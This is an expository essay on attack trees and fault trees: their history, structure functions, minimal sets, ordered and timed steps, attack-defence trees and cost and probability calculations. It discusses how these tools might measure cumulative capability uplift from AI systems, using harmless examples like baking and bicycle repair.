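# Attack trees, fault trees and the measurement of cumulative capability uplift

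## Attack trees, fault trees and the idea of uplift

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an adversary's goal into the steps that would achieve it. Security engineers use attack trees to find the weak points of a building, a program or a network. Safety engineers use a similar diagram, the fault tree, which starts from an accident and traces it back to the failures that could cause it. Both diagrams distinguish outcomes that require all of several conditions from outcomes that require any one of them. The same distinction applies to what a person must know, own and be able to do before finishing a task. A tree might therefore show how far someone has progressed towards a dangerous task, and how much an AI system has helped them. However, measuring a person's progress with such a tree is much harder than drawing it.

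The standard example is a safe. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, an article for the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, put the opening of a safe at the top of a tree and asked what would bring it about. In outline, the main branches run:

- Open the safe (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner (OR)
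      - Bribe the owner
      - Threaten the owner
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen to the owner's conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install it badly, so that it opens easily later

The goal is at the top, and every entry below it is a subgoal or a step. An OR node requires only one of the steps below it, so a burglar who can cut the safe open does not need the combination. An AND node requires all of them. Eavesdropping is an AND node because the burglar must be listening when the owner says the combination. The entries at the bottom, which the analyst has not broken down, are basic steps. Picking the lock is a basic step only because Schneier did not divide it further, and a locksmith could split it into a dozen steps.

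Schneier marks each basic step as possible or impossible and carries the marks up the tree. An OR node is possible if anything below it is, and an AND node only if everything below it is. With his made-up marks, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Each is a minimal set, meaning a set of basic steps that reaches the goal but would fail if any step were removed. He points out that the tree is incomplete and invites readers to think of other attacks.

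### From missiles to computer security

Fault trees are about thirty years older than attack trees. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised them in the early 1960s for Minuteman, a US intercontinental ballistic missile. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a booklet for aircraft designers, dates the idea to 1962. Ericson's (1999) short history of the method begins in 1961 and credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs. Boeing then applied the method to the rest of the missile programme and to aircraft design.

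*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a NASA manual, reports that the Minuteman analysts needed only three trees, covering inadvertent programmed launch, accidental motor ignition and faulty launch. The handbook uses the case to argue for starting from failure, because people can agree that an aircraft has crashed even if they have disagreed for years about whether it is a success, and because modelling everything that counts as success might take several hundred diagrams.

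The method spread unevenly. An estimate early in the Apollo programme put the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back so low that NASA was reluctant to use such numbers until after it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was more enthusiastic. From 1975 it ran a course on system safety and reliability that more than 200 of its staff and contractors attended, and in 1981 it published the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, which became the main technical guide to the subject well beyond nuclear power.

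Security engineers borrowed the form from there. At Sandia National Laboratories, Paulus, Olson and Woellhart (1981) were already using logic trees to evaluate physical security in *Generic Physical Protection Logic Trees*. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), in their survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, credit the first graphical model of attacks to Weiss, who published "threat logic trees" in 1991, followed by Amoroso in 1994. They find the name "attack trees" first in *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology*, by Salter, Saydjari and colleagues (1998), which Schneier co-wrote. Schneier's book *Secrets and Lies* credits him with inventing the attack tree. He has a decent claim to the name, since he used it in his patent, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (1998), filed in December 1996, but the idea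 is at least five years older than that filing.

### Chance and choice

In their plain versions the two kinds of tree are the same mathematical object, as Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga showed in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (2021). Their illustration is a wooden gate. It breaks if the planks rot, or if the hinges rust, and the hinges rust only if they are iron, the air is humid and enough time passes. An intruder, for their part, gets through by cracking the planks, or by dislodging the hinges, which takes a fragile alloy, a crowbar and enough strength. Write $a$ for the planks and $b$, $c$, $d$ for the three conditions on the hinges, and both stories come down to the same formula:

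$$a \lor (b \land c \land d)$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\land$ means "and".

The important difference is that components fail by chance, while adversaries choose what to try. Suppose an OR node has two branches, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. A machine runs both risks at once, so if they are independent its probability of failing is $0.5 + 0.3 - 0.15 = 0.65$. An attacker who gets only one attempt takes the better branch and succeeds with probability 0.5, though one with time to try both would do better. If both the failure and the attack also need a further step with probability 0.7, their probabilities fall to 0.455 and 0.35, the values Budde and colleagues obtain by reading one small tree first as a fault tree and then as an attack tree. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021), a survey of fourteen methods for analysing accidents and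 attacks together, describes the same difference.

Because attackers can choose, they may also switch to another attack when one becomes more expensive. In one version of the safe tree, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. Schneier supposes that the person who knows the combination gets a pay rise, so that a bribe would now cost $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker gives up on bribery and, presumably, hires thugs. By contrast, replacing the gate's planks does not make its hinges rust faster.

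Neither fault trees nor attack trees describe a learner well. People teaching themselves choose among branches, but they also learn some things by accident, keep most of what they learn, and may not yet have a goal. This is one reason arithmetic that works for failures or attacks needs a new justification before anyone applies it to what a person has learned.

### Prerequisites, baselines and uplift

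A prerequisite is anything a task requires, whether knowledge, skill, material, equipment or access. The prerequisites for baking a loaf of bread include flour, water, a raising agent, the use of an oven, a recipe and some practice. The baker needs all of them, so they are joined by an AND node. The raising agent is an OR node, because either packet yeast or a sourdough starter will do. A starter is also made from flour and water, so obtaining flour is a step shared by two branches. A diagram with shared steps is strictly no longer a tree, though people still call it one.

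Some of the practice is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing and find hard to put into words. Experienced bakers can tell by touch when dough has been kneaded enough, but someone who has only read a description of the feeling in a recipe may not recognise it.

The baseline is what an actor could do without the AI system under assessment. It is almost never zero. For example, someone learning to bake has cookbooks, videos and the recipe on the flour packet, and may have a neighbour who bakes. The baseline also varies a great deal from person to person, which is easy to forget when speaking of "the" baseline.

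Uplift is the increase over the baseline that the AI system provides. A chatbot that recites the recipe on the packet provides none. One that looks at a photograph of a collapsed loaf and correctly explains that the dough rose for too long may provide quite a lot, at least to a beginner with nobody else to ask. Measuring uplift means comparing how the baker does with and without the chatbot, but only one of these ever happens. A record of the conversation shows what the chatbot told the baker, but not how the baker would have done without it.

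Cumulative uplift is the total uplift an actor has gained over many uses. For example, a cyclist might ask an AI system about brake pads in January, gear cables in February and a buckled wheel in March. No single answer would make the cyclist a mechanic, but by summer the cyclist may be doing repairs that would once have gone to a shop. The total depends on how much each answer adds, not on the number of answers. A second explanation of brake pads might add nothing, while one small fact that completes a repair might add a great deal.

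Coverage is the share of a task's requirements that an actor already has, from any source. To mend a puncture, for example, a cyclist needs tyre levers, a patch, glue, a pump and the ability to find the hole. A cyclist with everything but the glue has four of the five prerequisites but still can't mend the tyre. Coverage can also be high when an AI system has provided no uplift. A mechanic with twenty years' experience has nearly full coverage of bicycle repair, and an AI system that answers all the mechanic's questions may have added nothing to it.

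A threshold is a stated level at which a developer or authority must act. For example, a cycling club might rule that once a member has learned to service brakes, an instructor must check the work before the member touches anyone else's bicycle. AI companies and lawmakers set thresholds for much more serious capabilities, and it is difficult in the same way to tell when someone has crossed one.

### Description, estimation and following a person

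The oldest use of a tree is to describe the ways to reach a goal, which requires no numbers. Stamatelatos and colleagues insist that a fault tree is a qualitative model that analysts may then quantify, and they value what analysts learn from it about causes as highly as any probability. In *Threat Modeling*, the security engineer Adam Shostack (2014) reproduces a tree of workplace fraud from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, which drew on fraud that investigators had uncovered. He also discusses a large set of trees that a university team built for the US Election Assistance Commission. The team collected threats from the literature, brainstorming and its own research. It then tried and failed to sort them into a tree as a group, so individuals had to do it instead. Even a purely descriptive tree therefore depends on someone's judgement about how to group its contents.

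Engineers also use trees to estimate how likely the goal is. In Boeing's six-step procedure, the analyst defines the undesired event, studies the system, draws the tree, collects data, calculates the probability and examines the results. Failure rates for small components come from operating experience or laboratory tests, which is a large part of why the method works. Human reliability was harder to measure. Even though Boeing could observe trained crews doing defined tasks in flight simulators, it admitted in the booklet that turning human capability into numbers had been "a slow and sometimes painful process".

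Analysts have used these trees for description and estimation for decades, but using them to follow one person's progress towards a goal is newer. The tree stays fixed, and the analyst updates the marks on it as the person gains a skill or a piece of equipment, to show how much is still missing at any moment.

The closest precedent for following a person probably comes from the nuclear industry. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that the industry commonly uses fault trees for monitoring. The diagram stays fixed, and analysts recalculate it as they learn of defects, near failures and ageing parts. But a plant operator owns the valves and can send someone to look at them, whereas an AI developer sees, at most, the questions that a user puts to its own system.

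Security analysts already match attack trees to people. Salter and colleagues describe adversaries by their resources, access and risk tolerance, and keep only the attacks that fit. Schneier does much the same with skill, money and willingness to go to jail, and remarks that anyone worried about bored graduate students can usually ignore bribery and blackmail. But these profiles describe types of adversary, and the analyst fixes them in advance. Nobody in that tradition was trying to update a named individual's profile from week to week.

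Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) note in *An ontological lens on attack trees* that technically nothing prevents people from using attack trees to model goals unrelated to security. This is partly a complaint, because the symbols are so general that analysts have let a node stand for an action, an event, a situation or a physical object, sometimes mixing these within one tree. The calculations make sense only because everyone silently assumes an attacker who picks the best option.

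A tree of prerequisites needs different assumptions, stated explicitly. In the safe tree, a mark on a basic step means that an attacker can take it or has taken it. In a tree about bread, "flour" is an object, "knead the dough" is an action, and "knows when to stop kneading" is knowledge that a person may lose after a year without practice. AND and OR can combine marks on all three, but whether the result measures coverage depends on the evidence for each mark. Asking a chatbot about kneading is weak evidence that a person can knead.

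## Which sets of steps reach the goal

A tree sorts every possible set of completed steps into those that reach the goal and those that do not. Budde and Stoelinga (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, define this sorting with a structure function. It takes a node $v$ and a set $A$ of basic steps that someone has completed, and returns 1 if those steps achieve the node and 0 if they do not:

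$$f(v, A) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is a basic step and } v \in A \\ 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is an OR node and } f(u, A) = 1 \text{ for some } u \text{ directly below } v \\ 1 & \text{if } v \text{ is an AND node and } f(u, A) = 1 \text{ for every } u \text{ directly below } v \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The value at the top node, written $f(A)$, shows whether the set of steps $A$ reaches the goal. It depends only on which steps are in the set, not on their order, how long they took or who helped.

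Schneier's safe is small enough to work through by hand. It has nine basic steps, once blackmail joins bribes and threats among the ways to get the combination from the owner. Write $p$ for picking the lock, $w$ for finding the combination written down, $b$, $t$ and $k$ for bribing, threatening and blackmailing the owner, $l$ for listening to the owner's conversation, $s$ for getting the owner to say the combination, $c$ for cutting the safe open and $i$ for installing it badly. Each letter is 1 if the step is in $A$ and 0 if it is not, so that

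$$f(A) = p \lor w \lor b \lor t \lor k \lor (l \land s) \lor c \lor i$$

To find the minimal sets, start at the bottom. A basic step has one minimal set, which contains only itself. An OR node takes over all the minimal sets of the nodes below it. An AND node joins one minimal set from each node below it, in every combination. For the safe, this gives:

- Eavesdrop: $\{l, s\}$
- Get the combination from the owner: $\{b\}, \{t\}, \{k\}, \{l, s\}$
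- Learn the combination: $\{w\}, \{b\}, \{t\}, \{k\}, \{l, s\}$
- Open the safe: $\{p\}, \{c\}, \{i\}, \{w\}, \{b\}, \{t\}, \{k\}, \{l, s\}$

The nine steps form $2^9 = 512$ possible sets, and 509 of them open the safe. The three that fail are doing nothing, only listening, and only getting the owner to say the combination. The eight minimal sets give the same information as the full list of 509, because a set opens the safe exactly when it contains at least one minimal set.

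The safe has so few minimal sets because almost all its nodes are OR nodes. An AND node multiplies together the numbers of minimal sets from its branches. A packed lunch that needs one of two breads, one of two fillings and one of two drinks has eight minimal sets, and a task with ten such two-way choices has 1,024.

The shortcut of using minimal sets depends on a property that Budde and Stoelinga call coherence, which means that completing an extra step can never undo success. Plain trees have this property because their AND and OR nodes cannot require a step to be absent. Completing another step can therefore change a node's value from 0 to 1, but never from 1 to 0, at any level of the tree.

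Coherence often fails in practice because completing one step can undo another. A baker who dissolves yeast and then pours boiling water over it has completed one more step but no longer has live yeast. A plain tree can record this only by removing the yeast from $A$. Coherence also covers only added steps, so it doesn't guarantee that the goal is still reached when a step is lost, such as when someone stops practising a skill.

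Minimal sets also show that completing a step does not always reduce the number of steps an attacker still needs. A burglar who has spent weeks listening to the owner is one step away from opening the safe, but so is a burglar who has done nothing, because either of them could cut it open.

### Repeated steps and redrawn trees

Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, interpret trees slightly differently, treating an attack as a multiset of basic steps, in which the same step can appear more than once, and a tree as a set of such attacks. Their example is a tree of ways to get a free lunch. On one branch, the diner orders a meal and then either sneaks out through the bathroom window or just runs, which counts as two attacks. On another, someone pretends to work at the restaurant, takes a little food from each customer's plate and finds a quiet place to eat it. When they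 discard the branches and keep only the basic steps, the whole tree reduces to six attacks.

Counting repeated steps makes no difference in the lunch tree, where no attack uses a step twice, but it does when branches share a step. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) compares sets, which ignore repeats, with multisets, which count them, using an office with a turnstile and a secured door. A forged badge ($F$) works at both. The attacker can instead distract the guard at the turnstile ($D$) or follow an employee through the door ($S$). With sets, the AND node at the top first produces $\{F\}$, $\{D, F\}$, $\{F, S\}$ and $\{D, S\}$. Two of these contain $F$ and an unnecessary step, so the minimal sets are $\{F\}$ and $\{D, S\}$. With multisets, all four combinations remain, and $\{F\}$ becomes $\{F, F\}$, with one badge for the turnstile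 and another for the door. The cheapest attack costs 100 dollars with sets and 110 with multisets.

Whether to count a repeated prerequisite once or each time it is needed depends on what it is. Someone who has learned to knead can knead any number of loaves, so sets, which count each step once, suit knowledge. Flour gets used up, so a baker who needs it for the starter and again for the dough needs two lots, and an analyst who marks flour as simply "obtained" may miss a shortage. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) notes more generally that in propositional logic doing something twice is the same as doing it once, which makes the logic a poor fit for scenarios with repeated actions. A tree of prerequisites will often mix knowledge with materials, and then neither way of counting is right for the whole tree.

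Two trees can also look different and mean the same thing. One tree for gathering the ingredients of dough might run:

- Have the ingredients (AND)
  - Get flour
  - Get water
  - Get a raising agent (OR)
    - Buy packet yeast
    - Borrow a neighbour's starter

Another cook might prefer to keep the two kinds of bread apart:

- Have the ingredients (OR)
  - For yeast bread (AND)
    - Get flour
    - Get water
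    - Buy packet yeast
  - For sourdough (AND)
    - Get flour
    - Get water
    - Borrow a neighbour's starter

Both cooks' trees have the minimal sets {flour, water, yeast} and {flour, water, starter}, and counting repeated steps doesn't change these sets. Mauw and Oostdijk give two rules for turning one such tree into another. When a member of an AND group has only one group of steps below it, the first rule moves those steps into the group above. When a member has several alternatives below it, the second rule copies the whole group once for each alternative. This copying turns the first cook's tree into the second cook's. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that the rules never change a tree's attacks, and that any tree can be turned into any other with the same attacks by applying the rules in either direction.

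Counting filled boxes is an unreliable way to measure progress, because the count can change when someone redraws the diagram. A cook with flour and water has filled two of the four bottom entries in one drawing and four of the six in the other, with the same ingredients.

### Whether the lower steps achieve the one above

If the cook renamed the top node "make dough", the structure function would not change. It would still return 1 once the cook had flour, water and yeast, even if nobody had mixed them. The function is built from the analyst's decomposition, so it cannot be used to detect errors in that decomposition.

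It is not obvious what a correct decomposition would be. Oliveira and colleagues list six things that an AND node might mean. The lower steps could be parts of a larger event, as kneading is part of making bread. They could cause that event, either on one occasion or as a regular pattern. They could be parts of what somebody intends, or events that contribute to a goal. Or the node could be purely logical, true whenever all the statements below it are true. Oliveira and colleagues suspect that two people who separately draw a tree of the same scenario will produce completely different trees, but they did not test this.

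Nishihara, Souma and colleagues (2022), in *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects*, find the same confusion within single trees. The lower steps on one branch describe the step above in more detail, those on another are events that come before it, and those on a third are a mixture of the two. The researchers also point out that an attack tree does not itself establish that its decompositions are valid, and that most earlier work had not covered in detail how to check them. Schneier advises drawing the tree, giving it to someone else to add whatever they think of, and repeating this, perhaps over several months. Reviewers may well notice that a step such as mixing the dough is missing, but their agreement is evidence about the tree only to the extent that they know the subject.

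Nishihara and colleagues propose writing down the effect of each step and checking whether the combined effects of the lower steps imply the effect of the step above. For the dough, the lower steps put flour, water and yeast in the kitchen, which does not imply that there is dough. They apply the method to the network inside a vehicle. Someone still has to state the effects correctly, but it is easier to argue about "there is flour in the kitchen" than about a box labelled "flour".

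Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy (2017), in *Is my attack tree correct?*, go further and test a tree against a model of the system. The model lists every state the system can be in and every move between states. Each node has a starting condition and a finishing condition, so a goal becomes the set of all paths through the model from one to the other. Write $P$ for the paths that achieve a node's goal and $R$ for the paths that satisfy the steps below it, combined as the node requires. They define four properties:

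- Meet ($R \cap P \neq \emptyset$): at least one path does both.
- Under-Match ($R \subseteq P$): every path that satisfies the lower steps achieves the goal.
- Over-Match ($R \supseteq P$): every path that achieves the goal satisfies the lower steps.
- Match ($R = P$): the two sets of paths are the same.

In an example from Audinot and colleagues, an intruder wants to reach a room in a building without a camera detecting them, either through a window or through two locked doors. If the room also has a roof window that the tree leaves out, the tree has Under-Match but not Over-Match, because all its routes work but it doesn't include every route that works. The researchers consider Under-Match enough for finding a vulnerability, while a defender designing countermeasures needs Over-Match. They expect hand-drawn trees to have Match only rarely. Experts who work from example scenarios can usually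 count on Meet, but that is a weak guarantee.

The distinction also applies to prerequisites. An analyst needs Under-Match to conclude that a cook who has completed a minimal set can make bread. Concluding that a cook who has not completed any minimal set cannot make bread requires Over-Match, because there may be a recipe the analyst doesn't know. A tree could support only one of these conclusions.

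These methods require a model of the system, and nobody has a list of every state that a person learning to bake can be in. Oliveira and colleagues object that such methods only move the ambiguity from the tree to the model. That seems a little harsh for software, where the model can be built from the program itself. *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification* (2026) shows how to derive an attack tree from a model of a whole program. The tree is a formula with a proof that the bad outcome cannot happen when the formula is false. It is therefore exhaustive by definition, but only for attacks that the model can represent.

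### What counts as success

Even with a good decomposition, it may be unclear whether somebody's steps achieved the goal. Mantel and Probst (2019), in *On the Meaning and Purpose of Attack Trees*, point out that Mauw and Oostdijk and several of their successors define precisely which steps make up an attack, but never connect those steps to the goal at the top. As far as the mathematics goes, the goal is a decoration. Mantel and Probst instead look at a complete record of what happened, including the actions of other people and of the system, and ask whether a particular attack achieved a particular goal in it. They find three matters on which sensible people could differ:

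| | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Purity: what else may happen between the steps? | Anything; anything except other actions by the attacker; no other actions at all |
| Persistence: how long must the goal hold? | At one moment; from some moment onwards |
| Causality: when must the goal hold? | At any time; after the first step; after the last step; immediately after the last step |

Any combination of answers is possible, so there are $3 \times 2 \times 4 = 24$ criteria, and Mantel and Probst say that others could add more. They give a reason for each answer. Someone who steals money to spend it needs to have it only for a while, whereas someone who steals a system's master key may want to keep knowing the key when the system changes it. There are reasons to be strict about what happens between the steps, since an attacker might forget a key before using it, or the system might replace it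 first.

They use a bank robbery to show what can go wrong with a lenient criterion. Eva's attack has four steps: enter the bank, draw a pistol, take a million dollars and leave. Suppose Eva enters the bank, leaves, draws the pistol outside, puts it away, goes back in, applies for a loan of a million dollars, takes the money and leaves. All four steps occur in the right order, and Eva has the million immediately after the last one. If anything may happen between the steps, this counts as a successful robbery, even though the money is a loan that Eva has to repay.

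Mantel and Probst then tried to identify the criteria that five earlier approaches had used, and found it much harder than they expected. Two allowed anything to happen between the steps, and three allowed nothing. None required the goal to last. Where they could identify a criterion for causality, it required the goal to hold immediately after the last step. They could not classify the correctness properties of Audinot and colleagues, because those concern paths of states rather than attacks, and an analyst cannot easily tell from a path which actions to prevent.

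Persistence is the easiest of the three to apply to a learner, since a person who baked one good loaf last year may or may not be able to bake another. Causality is harder to apply. All four answers concern timing, and even the strictest can be met when the goal comes about for some other reason. If someone asks a chatbot about kneading and then bakes a good loaf, the events meet the criterion, but the person may have been able to bake the loaf anyway, so this does not establish uplift.

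Mantel and Probst also use their criteria to distinguish correctness from completeness. A tree is correct if every attack in it achieves the goal in at least one possible course of events, and complete if it includes every such attack. So a correct tree could contain an attack that works once in a thousand attempts, and the structure function would still return 1 for it.

### Steps in order

Someone who pours cold water into a teapot, adds the tea and then boils an empty kettle has completed every step of making tea. To exclude this, analysts use a sequential AND node, or SAND, which requires all the steps below it in order from left to right:

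- Make tea (SAND)
  - Prepare (AND)
    - Boil the water
    - Put tea in the pot
  - Pour the water into the pot

Boiling the water and adding the tea can happen in either order, but both must happen before pouring. Jhawar and colleagues observe that neither sets nor multisets can express this. They represent each attack as a graph whose edges are steps, joined end to end where the order matters and side by side where it does not. Making tea becomes $(\text{boil} \parallel \text{add tea}) \cdot \text{pour}$, where $\parallel$ means side by side and the dot means "and then". Mantel and Probst instead list the possible sequences, which here are (boil, add tea, pour) and (add tea, boil, pour). Their list cannot represent adding the tea while the kettle boils, which would matter when calculating how long the tea takes.

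Kordy and colleagues note that a SAND node is also called a priority AND, an ordered AND or an O-AND, and that the order sometimes reflects priority rather than time. Trees are usually called dynamic if they contain SAND nodes and static if they don't.

For a dynamic tree, the set $A$ is not enough to decide whether someone has reached the goal. Budde and Stoelinga add an ordering, where $a \prec b$ means that step $a$ must finish before step $b$ starts. They have to exclude trees that contradict themselves, such as one where the same attack needs two branches, one requiring $a$ before $b$ and the other $b$ before $a$. In their example, a pickpocket succeeds through luck or skill. Luck is a SAND node because the pickpocket must first walk next to the victim, and then a traffic accident must happen nearby. Skill requires walking next to the victim and having fast fingers, and it is a plain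 AND node because the pickpocket always has fast fingers.

Most knowledge doesn't have to be learned in the order it is used. A baker has to knead the dough before baking it, but can learn about ovens before learning to knead. A SAND node in a tree of actions may therefore become a plain AND node in a tree of what the person must know.

### Steps that expire

Steps completed in the right order can still fail if too much time passes between them. If a bus ticket lasts for 90 minutes, a passenger who buys one at nine and boards at noon has completed both steps in order but has no valid ticket. The tree needs a node that depends on time as well as order. Coherence then fails in a new way, because waiting alone can put a previously reachable goal out of reach.

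One way to build such a node is with timed automata, which are diagrams of states with clocks that determine when each move is possible. The survey *Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security* (2022) dates their use with attack trees to 2015. Nishihara and colleagues describe a version by André and colleagues in which each basic step has its own automaton, and the node above runs the automata in parallel or in series, depending on its type. For the ticket, a clock would start at the purchase, and boarding would be possible only while the clock read less than 90 minutes.

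Arnold and colleagues instead reduce a tree to a curve that gives the probability of success by each time $t$. Jhawar and colleagues point out that the curve no longer shows the individual steps. It may be enough for someone who only wants to know how soon an attack could succeed, but anyone following a person's progress wants to see which steps are missing.

### Moves that cancel a step

Attack-defence trees add a second player. Suppose that a child wants a biscuit from a tin on a shelf, and has to stand on a chair ($c$) and open the lid ($l$). A parent can cancel the effect of the chair by moving the tin to a higher shelf ($h$), and the child can cancel that by putting a box on the chair ($x$). If $D$ is the set of steps the parent takes and $A$ is the set the child takes, then

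$$f(D, A) = l \land c \land (\lnot h \lor x)$$

where $\lnot$ means "not". The set $\{c, l\}$ gets the biscuit if the parent does nothing and fails if the parent moves the tin, while $\{c, l, x\}$ works either way. An extra step by the child still never undoes success, but an extra step by the parent can. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) uses pairs of this kind, with one list of choices for the defender and one for the attacker.

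Kordy and colleagues explain that an analyst can break a defence in an attack–defence tree down into steps and add the attacker's countermoves to it. A rival design, the attack countermeasure tree, does not allow this, but it does distinguish detecting an attack from mitigating it. For example, a parent who hears the chair scrape across the floor has detected the attempt but has not yet moved the tin.

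In a tree of prerequisites, the defender would mostly act on materials, equipment and access, because knowledge is harder to take away. The parent can move the tin or lock away the chair, but cannot easily make the child forget where the biscuits are.

The parent also has to move the tin in time. *Semantics of Attack-Defense Trees for Dynamic Countermeasures* (2023) reports that researchers had extended attack trees with defences and with ordered steps, but that trees with both had no formal meaning. It defines one by treating each tree as a set of possible sequences of events and adding an operator for countermeasures. Moving the tin before the child climbs up is then a different sequence from moving it after the child has eaten the biscuit, although the parent takes the same step in both.

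## Putting costs and probabilities on the steps

A structure function separates success from failure, but analysts usually want to know more than that, such as what the cheapest attack costs, how much skill the easiest one takes, or how likely the goal is. The standard method gives each basic step a value and carries the values up the tree, using one rule at OR nodes and another at AND nodes. The possible values and the two rules together form an attribute domain. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, list the common ones:

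| Quantity | At an OR node | At an AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Smallest | Sum |
| Shortest time, one step after another | Smallest | Sum |
| Shortest time, steps at once | Smallest | Largest |
| Lowest required skill | Smallest | Largest |
| Probability of the likeliest attack | Largest | Product |
| Greatest damage | Largest | Sum |

Costs add up at an AND node because the attacker has to pay for everything below it. The skill required is that of the hardest step, because someone who can do that step can presumably do the easier ones too. This assumes a single scale of skill, which is convenient when modelling burglars but doubtful for learners, since someone who is good at one task, such as baking, may be unable to do a different one, such as repairing the oven.

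The cost rules produced Schneier's figures for a burglar without special equipment: $20,000 for the bribe and, by implication, $60,000 for threats. Suppose the other steps cost what is shown here, with an infinite cost for the two that need tools:

- Open the safe (OR): $20,000
  - Pick the lock: ∞
  - Learn the combination (OR): $20,000
    - Find it written down: $75,000
    - Get it from the owner (OR): $20,000
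      - Bribe the owner: $20,000
      - Threaten the owner: $60,000
      - Blackmail the owner: $100,000
      - Eavesdrop (AND): $60,000
        - Listen to the owner's conversation: $20,000
        - Get the owner to say the combination: $40,000
  - Cut the safe open: ∞
  - Install it badly: $100,000

The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree. Eavesdropping costs $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000. Getting the combination from the owner costs the smallest of $20,000, $60,000, $100,000 and $60,000, and that $20,000 passes unchanged to the top. After the pay rise, when the bribe costs $80,000, the result is $60,000, the cost of either threats or eavesdropping.

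This bottom-up algorithm visits each node once, so it is fast even on a large tree. It is still in use. *Quantifying the Risk of Software Attacks Using Formal Verification* uses it to carry likelihood and impact up its trees, and notes that a richer logic could also find, for example, the smallest attack that avoids a certain step.

The two rules have to fit together. Mauw and Oostdijk's condition is that the AND rule must distribute over the OR rule, as addition does over taking the minimum:

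$$a + \min(b, c) = \min(a + b,\ a + c)$$

An attribute domain with this property is a semiring. The left and right sides describe different drawings of the same tree, like the two cooks' drawings of the dough, so without the property the answer can depend on which drawing is used. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give the cost of defending against every attack as an example where the property fails. Suppose a parent wants to stop a child from making dough, and locking up the flour costs $3, the yeast $2 and the sourdough starter $2. The parent has to block every alternative at an OR node, so we add the costs there, but only one requirement at an AND node, so we take the smallest cost. The first cook's drawing gives $\min(3, 2 + 2) = 3$, and the second cook's gives $\min(3, 2) + \min(3, 2) = 4$. The right answer is $3, since locking up the flour once stops both kinds of bread.

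### What does it cost?

The analyst must also know which pair of rules the question calls for. In case studies, Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, noticed that people who worked with the pictures and people who worked with the mathematics often meant different things by the same quantity. Their example is "What are the costs of the considered scenario?", which could refer to the attacker's costs, the defender's or both. "What are the costs of the attacker?" is better but still doesn't specify the minimum, the maximum or the average.

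A harmless tree shows how far the answers can spread. For lunch, someone can make soup (20 minutes) and bake rolls (30 minutes), or order a pizza (45 minutes). "How long does lunch take?" has at least six answers, in minutes:

| | Soup, then rolls | Soup and rolls at once |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 45 | 30 |
| Average of the options | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| Longest | 50 | 45 |

Kordy and colleagues conclude that a question about one player must specify four things: the quantity, whether to take its minimum, maximum or average, which player it belongs to, and how the steps are carried out. The last includes whether steps run one after another or at once, and whether the attacker can reuse a tool. The player matters because one player's options add to what the other must do. For example, if a parent can protect the biscuits in either of two ways, the child has to be ready to overcome both, so the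 child's costs are added together at the parent's OR node.

Some questions need not specify whether they concern the attacker or the defender, because one side's answer determines the other's. If an attack has a 20% chance of succeeding, the defender has an 80% chance of success. Other questions take an outsider's point of view, such as how much electricity the attack and the defence use in total.

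A claim that an AI system has halved "the cost" of a task should specify whether that cost is in money or hours, whether it is for the cheapest route or the usual one, and whether it is for a novice or an expert.

"How likely is it?" is just as ambiguous. The table of rules gives the probability of the likeliest single attack. The other candidate is the total probability that the goal comes about, when each step $a$ happens independently with probability $p_a$:

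$$P = \sum_{A:\, f(A) = 1} \ \prod_{a \in A} p_a \prod_{a \notin A} (1 - p_a)$$

The sum covers every successful set of steps, including sets with unnecessary steps. In one of Kordy and colleagues' examples, three routes to a goal have probabilities of 0.16, 0.4 and 0.24, and the total is about 0.617, compared with 0.4 for the most likely route. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues point out that the total does not fit an attribute domain, because it also depends on the steps that do not happen. On a tree with no shared steps, analysts can still calculate it from the bottom up, by multiplying at AND nodes and using $p + q - pq$ at an OR node with two branches.

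Researchers have not always agreed on these definitions either. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2024), in *Attack tree metrics are operad algebras*, found four incompatible definitions of the shortest attack time for trees with ordered steps. He suggests that such disagreements arise because people differ over whether an attacker must complete a shared step once or once for each branch, and because they often define a quantity to suit the algorithm they plan to use.

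### Steps that serve two branches

Shared steps are where the bottom-up algorithm goes wrong. Take the tree

$$(a \lor b) \land (a \lor c)$$

with costs of 3 for $a$, 2 for $b$ and 2 for $c$. The algorithm picks the cheaper option on each branch and adds the results, $\min(3, 2) + \min(3, 2) = 4$. But $a$ satisfies both branches by itself and costs only 3. Each branch made the best choice for itself, and the two choices together were not the best for the tree.

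Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use a tree of the same shape to show a different mistake, with a cost of 2 for the shared step and costs of 3 and 4 for the other two. The shared step is now the lowest-cost option in both branches, so the algorithm counts its cost twice and returns 4, when the right answer is 2.

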